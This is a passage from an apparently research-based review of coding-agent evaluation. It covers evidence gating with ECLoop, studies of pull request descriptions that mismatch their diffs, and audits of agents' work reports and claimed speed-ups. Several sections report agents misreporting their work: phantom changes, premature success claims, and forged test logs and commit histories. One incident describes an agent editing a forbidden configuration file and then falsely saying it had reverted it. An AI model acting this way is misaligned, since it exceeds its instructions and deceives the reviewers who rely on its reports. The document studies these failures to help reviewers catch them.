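ECLoop sits between the agent and the repository. It checks only edits to source code and the submission of a finished patch, so the agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands without restriction. The agent still decides what to investigate and how to fix the bug.

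### From a bug report to a list of conditions

At the start of a task, ECLoop gives the bug report and an outline of the repository's structure to the same language model that drives the agent. The model lists the conditions to establish before editing or submitting. Nobody knows yet which function the agent will change, so a condition can name a role, such as "the function to be edited", "its callers" or "related implementations".

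Ordinary program analysis then connects the roles to actual code. ECLoop parses the source files and builds a call graph, which records which functions call which, along with a similar record of how classes relate. Each finished condition has four parts:

- the type of action it applies to, either an edit or a submission
- the piece of code it concerns
- the event that must appear in the trajectory, such as a command that displayed a certain function
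- a test that returns 1 if the event has occurred and 0 if it hasn't

ECLoop drops any condition that it can't put into this form. The model proposes the conditions but doesn't decide whether the agent has met them. An agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have read a file, because the trajectory must contain a command that displayed the code. A condition to reproduce the bug requires a recognisable failure in some command's output before the edit.

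### The two evidence gaps

ECLoop keeps two lists of missing evidence. In the definitions below, `C_t` is the set of conditions ECLoop has tied to actual code by step t, and `a_t` is the action the agent proposes at that step.

```
U_t      = { c in C_t : the trajectory so far does not satisfy c }
U_t(a_t) = { c in U_t : c applies to the action a_t }
```

At every step, ECLoop adds a list of missing evidence, the global evidence gap `U_t`, to the agent's prompt so that the agent can see what it still has to look at. ECLoop allows an edit or submission only if a second list, the action-specific evidence gap `U_t(a_t)`, is empty. If it checked the global list instead, an agent could not edit a function until it had also met conditions that matter only for submission.

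The missing caller from the shop example shows how the check works. Suppose the model has written three conditions: the agent must view the function before editing it, view the function's callers before editing the function, and run the existing tests before submitting. The agent has read `pricing/parse.py`, its unit tests and `checkout/cart.py`, and now wants to make `parse_price` raise an error.

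| Agent's next action | Global gap `U_t` | Action-specific gap `U_t(a_t)` | ECLoop's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit `parse_price` | View the caller in `imports/nightly.py`; run the tests | View the caller in `imports/nightly.py` | Holds the edit |
| Open `imports/nightly.py` | View the caller in `imports/nightly.py`; run the tests | Not checked | Lets it run |
| Edit `parse_price` | Run the tests | Empty | Lets it run |
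| Submit the patch | Run the tests | Run the tests | Holds the submission |
| Run the tests | Run the tests | Not checked | Lets it run |
| Submit the patch | Empty | Empty | Lets it run |

ECLoop can't determine which callers matter until the agent proposes its first edit. ECLoop then looks up `parse_price` in the call graph and adds a condition for each caller. The agent's text search had missed the nightly import because the function is renamed there, but a call graph that follows renamed imports would include it. The graph would still miss a connection that exists only in a configuration file, like the registry wiring in *Theory of Code Space*.

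ECLoop can hold an action on the same target three times. After that, the action goes ahead even if conditions remain unmet, and ECLoop records which ones. The limit presumably exists to keep an agent from getting stuck on conditions that are impossible to meet, but it also lets an agent get any edit through by proposing it repeatedly. The record of unmet conditions could be one of the most useful outputs for a reviewer, since it lists code that the agent didn't read before changing something around it.

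The check also depends on recognising an edit. An agent can change a file with a structured editor, a shell command or a short script. *Before the First Edit* (Varun, 2026) tested whether the guidance a scaffold is supposed to give before the first edit really arrives before it, by comparing Python files before and after every action. The agent changed source code in 15 of 76 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, short of the 20 the study had aimed for, and the guidance came first in all 15. Every change went through the structured editor, so the result doesn't cover edits made in other ways. Xu and colleagues report no such audit for ECLoop.

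### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.5 on all 500 tasks in two scaffolds, Codex CLI and a minimal research program called mini-swe-agent. Each agent attempted each task once with ECLoop and once without it. The "newly failed" column counts tasks that the agent solved without ECLoop but not with it.

| Scaffold and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Gain in points | Newly solved | Newly failed | Average tokens per task |
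| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 11.8 | 68 | 9 | 179,000 to 157,000 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 4.8 | 33 | 9 | 219,000 to 206,000 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 10.4 | 68 | 16 | 111,000 to 105,000 |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 5.0 | 35 | 10 | 165,000 to 162,000 |

The gains are unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001 for each), although an agent's results do vary from run to run. When Sam-Bodden ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 70 tasks with identical prompts, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, four tasks went from solved to unsolved and two from unsolved to solved. Chance alone should produce roughly as many losses as gains, but MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent gained 33 tasks and lost 9.

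Some of the individual changes are probably still due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the newly failed tasks to the limit on holds, because the agent kept proposing the same poorly supported action until the fourth attempt went through. That may explain many of the failures, but a few of the tasks would probably also have failed on a second run without ECLoop. Running the ordinary agent again would have shown how many.

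GPT-5-mini gained about twice as many points as MiniMax-M2.5, partly because it had more failures to recover. ECLoop reduced the number of unsolved tasks by 17% to 27% across all four configurations. For GPT-5-mini, though, the choice of scaffold mattered more than ECLoop. GPT-5-mini solved 50.8% of tasks in Codex CLI with ECLoop, fewer than in mini-swe-agent without ECLoop.

Agents used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens with ECLoop, even counting the extra reading and the call that writes the conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents did less work on edits that led nowhere. The largest saving in money was small, from $23.60 to $21.18 for all 500 tasks. These figures cover only model use, not the time it takes to build a call graph, which could be considerable for a large codebase.

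### Checking before the edit or reviewing after it

An alternative is to let the agent finish and then have it review its own patch. Xu and colleagues tried this with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its work and revises it up to three times. In mini-swe-agent, the share of tasks solved fell from 56.2% to 54.8% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. Self-review didn't help in these tests, but the drops are only seven and nine tasks, and the paper gives no significance test for them, so they are weak evidence that it did harm.

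Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing a patch afterwards can't make up for decisions based on too little evidence. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the two methods differ in more than timing. ECLoop gives the agent information from the call graph, such as the names of callers it hasn't read, and the Self-Refine reviewer doesn't get this information. In a fairer test, the reviewer of a finished patch would see the same unmet conditions. If that worked as well as ECLoop, the benefit would come from the information and not from holding the edit.

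The ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, gives some evidence on this. It used GPT-5-mini on 100 randomly chosen tasks.

| Version of ECLoop | Tasks solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 68 |
| Without showing the agent the global gap | 63 |
| Without updating the record after each observation | 59 |
| Without holding any action | 58 |
| With a prose summary in place of structured conditions | 58 |

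When ECLoop showed the agent the missing evidence but never held an action, the agent solved ten fewer tasks. This suggests that holding actions helps beyond showing the agent what evidence is missing. But ECLoop identifies a function's callers only when the agent proposes to edit that function, so the version without holds may never have named them, in which case the agent lost information as well as the restraint. The prose summary has a similar problem, since a program can't easily test whether a trajectory satisfies a paragraph of prose. With 100 tasks, the differences among the weaker versions are too small to rank the parts.

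It would also help to know how often ECLoop held an edit and what the agents did next. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the newly solved tasks involved a hold, or which kinds of condition the agents had failed to meet. If an agent responded to a hold by reading a caller and changing its patch, that would support the theory behind ECLoop. If most of the gain came from conditions about running tests, the explanation would instead be a simpler one, that agents do better when they have to test their work.

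### Viewed code and understood code

An empty gap means the agent has displayed certain code and run certain commands. In the shop example, ECLoop would make the agent open `imports/nightly.py`, but would still allow the edit if the agent overlooked the check for `None`. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may misinterpret what it has seen.

The record can also outlast the agent's access to the code. ECLoop checks conditions against the whole trajectory, so a function the agent viewed early in a session still counts as seen. If the scaffold later compacts the conversation, the model may have only a short summary of that function when it makes the edit. Sam-Bodden tested how much such summaries preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave, based on the classes' own tests. It got 27 right with the source, but only 4 with a summary of about 170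 tokens. It made no difference whether Claude or a much smaller model had written the summary. A condition that expired when the code left the context window would better reflect what the model can use, though it would also cause more rereading.

Another weakness is that the same model writes the conditions and works on the bug. If GPT-5-mini doesn't identify caching as part of a bug, it is unlikely to add a condition about the cache, and the gap can be empty while the most important file remains unread. The program analysis can fill in the names of callers, but only after the model has requested them. Xu and colleagues suggest using a stronger or independent model to write the conditions, but they haven't tested this. They also expect vague bug reports to produce worse conditions, and note that the reports in SWE-bench Verified are fairly clear.

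All 500 tasks are bug fixes in Python projects. It is unclear what the conditions would be for a new feature, which may have no callers yet and no failure to reproduce. Reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed are a harder case. A condition to reproduce the bug requires a failure in the output, so an agent working on repaired code could never meet it. ECLoop would hold the agent's unnecessary edit three times and then allow it. The holds might make the agent realise that there is nothing to fix, but unlike the best prompt in FixedBench, ECLoop doesn't present this as an acceptable result.

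### How much context a patch needs

The success of ECLoop seems to conflict with the finding that code around an edit adds little. On the 70 multi-file tasks that Sam-Bodden used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 when it saw every file the real fix changed in full, 23 when it saw the code to edit plus an outline of the rest, and 25 when it saw only the code to edit. None of the differences was statistically significant, but showing whole files used about 94,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 19,000 for showing only the code to edit. If a model can fix a bug after seeing only that code, it isn't obvious why reading callers first should help.

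Part of the answer is that Sam-Bodden's models already had the location of the edit. An agent often reads a caller to find out whether the bug is in the function or in the code that calls it. ECLoop may have helped mainly by leading agents to a better place to edit, and the study of context couldn't detect that kind of benefit.

The experiment also left out much of what ECLoop requires. Every version contained only files that the real fix had changed, so callers in other files were missing from all three. The models wrote a patch in one attempt and could not reproduce the bug or run a test. Sam-Bodden says these conditions were the least likely to reveal a benefit from context, because an agent in a loop can read more when it needs to.

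In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added a short description (215 tokens on average) of the calls around the edited functions. The model solved 26 tasks with it and 23 without it (p = 0.375). This comes closest to testing whether knowing about calls helps, but the three-task difference is well within the variation between identical runs.

The two studies are compatible if agents need to read broadly to choose an edit but need little context to write it. Both also score patches with hidden tests, which might not run every caller of the edited code, so the scores may not fully reflect the value of reading those callers.

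### The same answer on every run

Another possible safeguard is to run an agent several times and trust a plan that recurs. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studied this kind of stability in question answering. Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, answered 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. At the fourth step of every run, Mehta and Datta recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then measured how similar these states were across the ten runs of each question.

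Questions with more similar states tended to have runs of more consistent length (r = −0.35), mostly because the runs had found the same documents. But similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 62 questions, the model was right at least 80% of the time, and similarity averaged 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. On another 21, it was right at most 20% of the time and gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs, and similarity averaged 0.93. The difference in similarity could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The number of steps did vary about twice as much in the second group, which was one sign of trouble.

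Mehta and Datta also added an instruction to commit to one strategy partway through. Runs became 28% less variable than with filler text of the same length, but no more accurate. The study included no programming tasks, so the numbers may not apply to coding agents. Agreement between coding agents' runs still calls for caution, because ten runs that use the same faulty search will all miss the same caller. Repeated runs that produce the same plan add support for it only if they looked at different evidence.

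### File reads per edit in Claude Code

These experiments used benchmarks, and there is much less evidence about how often agents edit without reading in everyday work. In one public analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) examined 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 of his own Claude Code session files. InfoQ (2026) reports the same totals for an audit that Stella Laurenzo published on GitHub, so the two are probably not independent.

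| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to a file the agent had not recently read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The user's interruptions of the agent also rose, from 0.9 per thousand tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the third. The analysis attributes the decline to the model thinking less (writing less reasoning text before acting) and links it to the point when Claude Code began to hide that text.

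bcherny, who introduced himself as Boris from the Claude Code team, replied that hiding the thinking affected only the display. It also kept the text out of the saved logs, he wrote, which could have misled the analysis. But he confirmed two changes that could have reduced thinking. From 9 February, the newly released Opus 4.6 decided for itself how long to think, and in early March the default effort went down to medium.

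Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* called the lower default the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic had restored the higher setting on 7 April. The post also describes a bug, introduced on 26 March, that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In a third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write less. The post doesn't discuss reads per edit.

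The dates don't fit well with the changes that Anthropic reversed. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, before any of those changes. The arrival of Opus 4.6 and its new way of thinking fits the timing better, but a change in the user's own work might too. Even within the first period, the ratio had fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 in a week.

The first period is also a weak baseline. Judging from the percentages, it contained only about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the third, and most of the user's January logs had been lost. Between February and March, he increased his concurrent sessions from 1–3 to 10 or more, across more projects. About a quarter of the requests in March came from agents that other agents had started. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the analysis might have counted the edit as made without a recent read. Claude Opus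 4.6 wrote the analysis and ended it with a plea to Anthropic for more thinking, so the interpretation deserves less weight than the counts.

Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of whether the agent had read enough, because six reads of unrelated files would score higher than one read of the only caller. A developer with saved trajectories could instead count how many of each edited function's callers the agent had viewed before the edit, which is close to what ECLoop checks.

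## What agents say they changed and checked: pull request descriptions and failure reports

Counting the callers an agent viewed before an edit requires its trajectory. A reviewer on GitHub usually has only the pull request, which contains the diff (the lines added and removed) and the agent's description. The reviewer can use the diff to check the description's account of the change, but not any claim that the tests passed.

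### Scoring a description against its diff

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, January 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The sample comes from AIDev, a public dataset, and includes only closed pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars and a permissive licence. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the models behind them are much older than most of those discussed so far.

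The researchers gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

```
s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part measures whether the length of the description matches the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The task-type part measures whether the description's wording matches the pull request's label, such as "bug fix".

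Two of the researchers also read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (κ = 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then set the cut-off at 0.61, the value that best reproduced their labels, and counted any pull request below it as highly inconsistent. 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, fell below it.

The weights determine which errors the score can detect. If a description mentions new tests but no test file changed, the score can fall to 0.60, just below the cut-off, even when everything else fits. If the only fault is that the description is far too short for the change, the score can't fall below 0.70, and the pull request passes. A false sentence about what the code does might not lower the score at all. In the shop example, if the agent falsely wrote that the nightly import now handles the new error, the score would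 stay high as long as the right kinds of file had changed and the text read like a bug fix.

The 1.7% is therefore the share of descriptions that the score flagged, which may differ from the share that are misleading. On the 600 labelled pull requests, the score had 74% precision and 55% recall. Those figures are consistent with 31 flagged pull requests, 23 of them misaligned, and another 19 misaligned ones that the score missed. If the same error rates held for the whole dataset, about 4.6% of the descriptions would be misaligned. That is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 600 from every range of scores, which would overrepresent pull requests just above the cut-off. But the estimate leaves out milder cases, because the researchers counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned here.

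### Phantom changes, understated scope and placeholders

To find out what the mismatches were, the researchers read another 374 flagged pull requests, for a total of 974. They judged 432 of these to be partially or fully misaligned. They used GPT-5.2 to draft a list of eight types of mismatch, then two of the researchers refined the list and sorted the 432 by hand. The three most common types account for 86% of the 432. The first two examples in the table are invented, and the third uses a phrase that Gong and colleagues list as a warning sign.

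| Type | Share of the 432 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom changes: the description claims changes that the diff doesn't contain | 45.4% | "Adds tests for blank prices", with no test in the diff |
| Scope understated: the description omits significant changes | 22.0% | "Fixes a typo in the cart message", when the diff also makes `parse_price` raise an error |
| Placeholder or incomplete: the description is generic or template text | 18.8% | "I'm starting to work on it" |

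The other five types account for the remaining 14%. The 45.4% is a share of the mismatched descriptions, or about 196 pull requests, less than 1% of the dataset.

Phantom changes made up 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's mismatches, while 52.8% of Cursor's were understated descriptions. Every sentence in an understated description may be true, as with the incomplete maps in *Theory of Code Space*, so the reviewer has to start from the diff and look for changes that the description omits.

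Some phantom changes may come from unfinished jobs, in which the agent described work but never submitted it. Gong and colleagues' advice suggests this happens, because they tell users to verify that the agent committed its changes and reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty.

### Why inconsistent pull requests fail more often

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The paper's abstract describes the acceptance rate as "51.7% lower", but that is the difference in percentage points. The relative difference is about 65%.

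| Agent | Flagged | Flagged, accepted | Others, accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 58% of the flagged pull requests but only 11% of the others. Without Copilot, maintainers accepted about 62% of the flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20. Gong and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for the agent, the type of task, and the size of the change, and the flagged pull requests still did worse.

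This doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections. The regression included no measure of code quality or of whether the agent had finished. An agent that stops halfway can leave a description of much more work than it did. The missing code lowers the similarity score, and it would give the maintainer a good reason to reject the pull request even if the description had been accurate. This would explain why maintainers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests.

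The flagged pull requests also averaged fewer reviews (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). If reviewers had studied the code, found the description false and lost trust in the agent, we might expect more discussion. The figures fit better with maintainers closing obviously incomplete work, although the differences are small. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers would have to show reviewers the same diff with either an accurate or an inaccurate description.

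Flagged pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. This comparison depends heavily on a few slow cases. The paper's breakdowns by agent and by task cover 112 of the 115 merged pull requests in the flagged group, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. The other three must have averaged about five weeks to bring the overall figure to 55.8 hours. For the unflagged group, the breakdowns give an average of about 13 hours. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as 40 wasted hours per pull request, but time to merge includes nights, weekends and time in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone worked.

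### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

Gong and colleagues scored only agents, so their 1.7% rate can't be compared with how often people's descriptions fail the same test. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset with 6,618 by humans. They measured description quality on smaller samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests.

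A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message. Pham and Ghaleb measured how similar in meaning each description was to the commit messages, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for humans. They also had a language model write a commit message from each diff and compared it with the real one. The agents' messages were closer to the generated ones, scoring 0.72 against 0.68 for humans. GPT-4o also rated the agents' commit messages higher, with a median of 4 out of 10 against 2 for humans.

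Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits better than humans do but are worse at summarising a whole pull request. The pull request finding rests on a difference of 0.02, which is statistically significant but would be hard for a reader to notice. The measures for commit messages may also favour agents, because they score a message by how closely it resembles a language model's message or how highly a language model rates it. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Businge, 2026), a separate comparison of merged pull requests, found that agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the diff than humans'.

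None of these measures tests whether a description is true. An agent usually writes both the commit messages and the description, so if it claims in both that every caller has been updated, the two will match even if the nightly import still calls the old version. The studies therefore give little reason to think that agents describe their changes much better or worse than people do, at least in wording.

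### What a matching description leaves out

A pull request description can match its diff in every detail even when the design is wrong. In the shop example, the agent could have described every edit accurately, and the nightly import would still have crashed.

Pull request descriptions also contain claims about things outside the diff. "I ran the full test suite" is about a command, "nothing else calls this function" is about the rest of the codebase, and a claimed speed-up is about a measurement that someone would have to repeat. The evidence for claims about what an agent did is in its trajectory, or in the experience of the person who relied on those claims.

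### Unsupported claims in GitHub incident reports

Users have described many such experiences in public bug reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) draws on 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547. The researchers also searched 68,816 papers and selected 185 about failures of AI-generated code. They sorted both sets into 33 types of risk, three of which concern false or unsupported accounts of the agent's work.

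| Category | Definition | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | Claims to have done or investigated something, with no evidence of having done it | 86 | Claims repeatedly to have reverted an unauthorised change to a configuration file |
| Fabrication | Forges evidence, such as a terminal log, to make the work look complete | 53 | Invents a Git commit history after its change caused a crash |
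| False assurance | Presents a flawed or unchecked solution in an authoritative tone that discourages checking | 50 | Presents code as ready for production when it contains 16 serious security holes |

Al Hasan and Biswas use the names only to describe what the agent wrote, not to imply any intention behind it. None of the 185 papers covered any of the three categories.

The difference between deception and fabrication matters to a reviewer. If an agent writes "all tests pass", the reviewer can ask for the output, but a test log that the agent pastes into its message may be invented too. The scaffold's own record of the command and its output is better evidence because the model didn't write it. False assurance is harder to define because it depends on tone. The same flawed code would fall outside the category if the agent had said it hadn't tested the code.

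In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent wrote that it had undone the change and that the diff was clean. The change was still there, as the developer could have seen by running `git diff`.

Al Hasan and Biswas treat the sum of the three counts, 189, as the number of incidents, but one incident can have several labels, so the true number may be lower. The counts also depend on how the incidents were labeled. The table has 86 cases of deception, but the paper's separate analysis of the agents' behavior in the same incidents mentions 133 in bug-fixing and explanation tasks alone.

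The 86 cases of deception are 15.7% of the confirmed incidents, but nobody knows how many sessions those incidents came from. The counts therefore can't show how often deception occurs, even if every incident was classified correctly. People report only the problems they notice and consider worth reporting, so serious failures are overrepresented and undiscovered false claims are missing. Popular tools also get more reports.

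For the same reason, the incidents can't support the paper's broader conclusion that "autonomous agents rarely fail safely". An agent that stops, says it couldn't fix the bug and leaves the code alone gives its user little to report.

### Complaints in recorded sessions

Recorded sessions give a better idea of how often agents misreport their work, because they include work that nobody complained about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early.

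That percentage is a share of complaints, so it leaves out false claims that developers never noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that the share rose over time while the number of complaints per message fell. The rise may partly reflect a change of tools. Misreporting made up 26.7% of complaints in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editors, and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. Within each kind of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

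### Work reports checked against the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *RepoProbe*) examined reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. The researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections Tang and colleagues used, and obtained 435 usable reports, one per session. One researcher compared each report's claims with the preceding conversation and tool output, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%).

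A claim was unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it. An unfaithful claim may therefore be true by luck. In the shop example, the single-caller claim would have been true but still unfaithful if there had been no nightly import.

The 37% also combines trivial and serious errors. Most individual claims were sound. The paper later tests a detector on 2,356 of the claims, and the detector's published scores imply that about 480 of them, or a fifth, were unfaithful. More than half of the unfaithful claims were in the 57 reports that had three or more each.

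Yang and colleagues say their figure describes the sampled reports and isn't an estimate for the whole collection. SWE-chat contains public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses for which the model is known. The figure is therefore weak evidence about other agents or private company code.

### Real tests behind false claims

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of error in another set of 339 claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The proportions may differ for errors that nobody noticed or that the agent never admitted.

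Many of these agents had run a test. In one case, an agent repaired a plugin that hung on startup, then tested it in isolation with a stand-in for the host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung again the next time the user tried it. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", based on a health check that had tested the previous version.

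A reviewer learns more by asking which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and whether those match the claim than by asking only whether the agent ran a test, because both reports would pass that simpler check. An accurate report on the plugin would have said that the isolated test passed and that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the full program.

The same problem appears on a benchmark. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 184 requests that agents had failed to fulfil even though their last test run passed and their closing message claimed success. In 93 of them, the last run was the repository's own test suite. In the others, it was a script the agent had written or a run of selected tests. The agents' statements that the tests had passed could be accurate in all 184 cases, even though the work was wrong.

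Other agents report checks that they never ran on the final code. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent said that code worked or had been verified, although the final version had never been run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. A reviewer could catch this by checking whether the last edit came after the last test.

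The reports in *AgentSWE* that admitted failure were more reliable than those that claimed success. All nine unsupported reports on building and improving agents claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for a reviewer with limited time to check the claims of success first.

### Checking reports automatically

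A program can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the trajectory, using their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

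In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. Asking the simple question didn't catch this, but the detector did. The detector also raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that `npm install`, which installs a JavaScript project's dependencies, had created a lock file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates one, and the researchers had accepted the claim.

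The comparison doesn't show how much the list of errors helped, because the detector also had a fixed procedure and output format that the simple question lacked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors, which would inflate the detector's scores. The detector also needs the trajectory, which reviewers of a pull request often don't have.

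## Claimed speed-ups run again

Checking a claimed speed-up requires running the old and new versions of the code and comparing them. Qi, Li and colleagues did this in *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) for 53 agent pull requests, some of which maintainers had merged and others they had rejected.

Functional tests can't establish a speed-up, because they check only whether the code gives the right answer. If an agent gave `parse_price` a cache that never stored anything, all the shop's tests would still pass. A timing test is evidence of a speed-up only if it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A single timing isn't enough either. Qi and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment which found that changing the order in which a program's parts were linked, or the size of its environment settings, could make a speed-up look like a slowdown.

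### From 71,677 pull requests to 1,262 fixes

The pull requests come from a later version of AIDev, the dataset that Gong and colleagues used. Six agents, including Copilot, Codex, Devin and Claude Code, opened them before late October 2025, so the models are old. Qi and colleagues narrowed down the pull requests in three steps.

| Step | Pull requests left |
| --- | --- |
| Start with agent pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars | 71,677 |
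| Filter the text for wording typical of performance fixes | 7,660 |
| Have two language models classify each one, with a third to settle disagreements | 1,613 |
| Have the researchers classify the rest by hand | 1,262 |

The researchers kept a pull request if its main purpose was to make the software itself use less time, memory or other resources. Most of those they removed in the last step added features or restructured code and only mentioned performance. Spot checks suggest that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real fixes. Of the final 1,262 pull requests, maintainers had merged 625 and closed 480 without merging, and 157 were still open.

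### Six seconds to 70 milliseconds

Cal.com's scheduling software uses a function called `getSlots` to work out which times a visitor can book. According to a pull request from Devin, the function took about 6 seconds with hundreds of date ranges because it repeatedly went through every slot it had already found. Devin replaced this with a sorted lookup that stops at the first match, and reported that the time fell to about 70 milliseconds.

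Devin also added a performance test, which creates up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the function takes two seconds or more. Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the pull request, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. Nobody in the thread reported repeating the measurement.

If the new code takes 70 milliseconds, as claimed, a later change could make it 28 times slower and still pass the test's two-second limit, or 14 times slower and pass the one-second limit. The test would still catch a return to a six-second loop, but a pass shows only that the new code finishes in under two seconds. The six-second figure for the old code comes from Devin's own description.

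The claimed speed-up may be real, even though the record shows no check of it. The new method should be much faster on long lists, and the description's footer shows that someone at Cal.com had asked for the change. The maintainers may have known the problem well and tried the fix themselves without mentioning it.

In *Finding and fixing O(n²) performance bottlenecks*, a post on Cal.com's own site, Williams (2025) recommends timing important functions on every pull request and blocking merges that slow them down. One of the post's examples shows why a good explanation can't replace these timings. A function checks a time slot against a list of busy periods, and Williams explains that sorting the list lets the function stop early. But the function as printed sorts the whole list again on every call, which takes more work than going through the list once. Williams reports that the check became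 about ten times faster, so the real code may differ from the printed version, and a reader couldn't have predicted the result from the explanation.

### Two samples, two standards

Qi and colleagues ran merged and rejected fixes under different rules. In the table, "old" and "new" mean the code before and after the fix.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | 30 chosen by judgement from 216 that changed a test file | 30 drawn at random, by language, from those that reported a measurement |
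| Fixes that ran | 30 | 23 |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three workload sizes | 3 at one workload size |
| Standard | New code at least 5% faster, and as fast as any number claimed | At least half the claimed gain, or 1.2 times as fast if no number was claimed |
| Met the standard | 18 | 6 |
| Faster, but by too little | 3 | 4 |
| No clear gain, or worse | 9 | 13 |

Qi and colleagues tested only merged fixes that built with their tools and ran without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. They judged each fix on the largest of its three workloads. A fix met their delivery criterion if the new code's median running time was at least 5% lower, the difference was significant (p < 0.05), and the new code's runs beat the old code's consistently enough (Cliff's δ of at least 0.147). If the pull request claimed a specific speed-up, the 95% confidence interval for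 the measured speed-up also had to reach that figure.

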